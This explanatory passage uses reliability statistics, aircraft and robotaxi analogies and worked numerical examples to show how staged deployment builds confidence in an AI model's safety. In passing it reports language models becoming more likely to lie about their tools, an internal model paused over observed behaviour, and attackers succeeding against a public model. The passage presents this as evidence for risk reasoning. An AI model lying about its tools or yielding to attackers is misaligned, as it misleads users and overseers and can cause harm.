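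Even 80% confidence that a given behaviour will be no more common in a new language model may be too high. At least six of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including hateful content and lies about tools. A developer who expected no increase in each behaviour would have been right at most 70% of the time.

### Each stage as evidence for the next

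A developer can justify a deployment in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness (2014)* gives the example of a new aircraft type, which may make only about a thousand test flights before certification but 100 million or more flights in its lifetime. The tests need to support only the first six months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support the next six months with a larger fleet.

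In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident stays below an accepted level. Operation without accidents extends the horizon, but growing use reaches it sooner. For instance, a horizon of a million interactions lasts 100 days at 10,000 interactions a day, but only about 30 days if use starts at that level and doubles every ten days.

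Prior confidence largely determines how fast the stages can grow. If a developer has no opinion about the rate of a harmful event, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 95% chance of completing a stage without one only if the stage adds no more than about 5% to total use. Going from 10,000 to 10 million interactions then takes 135 stages. If the developer is instead 90% sure that the event can't occur, and has no opinion about its rate if it can, a stage that doubles total use has a 97.4% chance of passing without an event even in the worst case. Ten such stages are enough to reach 10 million.

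Staging doesn't prevent the first harmful event, but it limits how many follow. If the model fails once in 50,000 interactions, a full release covering 10 million interactions would produce about 200 harmful events. In a staged release, the first would probably occur within the first few stages, and the developer could then stop the release. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, similarly accept less confidence at launch if monitoring is stricter afterwards.

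Early operation is most informative when a bad system would fail often. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights and the other 10% have one in 100. The risk on a new model's first flight is then about one in 1,000, mostly because of the bad models. By Bayes' rule, 1,000 accident-free flights reduce it to about one in 7 million. If the bad models instead had one accident in 100,000 flights, 1,000 accident-free flights would hardly change the estimate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant to argue that initial doubt is reasonable even after a thorough assessment.

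In one documented case, OpenAI paused staff access to its internal model for long tasks because of behaviour it observed, so the small first stage worked as intended. But OpenAI retrained the model before restoring access, which makes it a new version in Zhao and colleagues' sense. The earlier record therefore counts only as far as OpenAI can show that the new version is no worse than the old one.

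The same question arises when a system expands to new places. By early 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in 10 American cities, with London planned for later that year (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). A clean record in Phoenix is weaker evidence of safety in London, where traffic drives on the left, than of continued safety in Phoenix.

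For language models, release stages often differ in their users. Suppose a developer first admits only vetted companies, and a million interactions pass without harm. The developer then opens the model to everyone, including attackers who send 0.1% of the requests and succeed 1% of the time. These attackers will cause about 100 harmful events in 10 million interactions, and no number of clean interactions with the vetted companies would have revealed this. Adding a tool that was absent from earlier stages creates the same problem. The developer could admit a small random sample of the later users at the start, or treat each new group or tool as a new first stage.

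Staged release also fails when a single event is intolerable, because a stage reveals the fault only after the event has happened. In the example with 90% prior confidence, a doubling of use could carry a 2.6% risk of an event. That may be acceptable if the event is an offensive reply, but not if it is help with a weapon that could kill thousands. To keep the risk below one in 10,000, a developer would need far stronger grounds for confidence before the first stage, or safeguards that prevent the harm even when the model fails.
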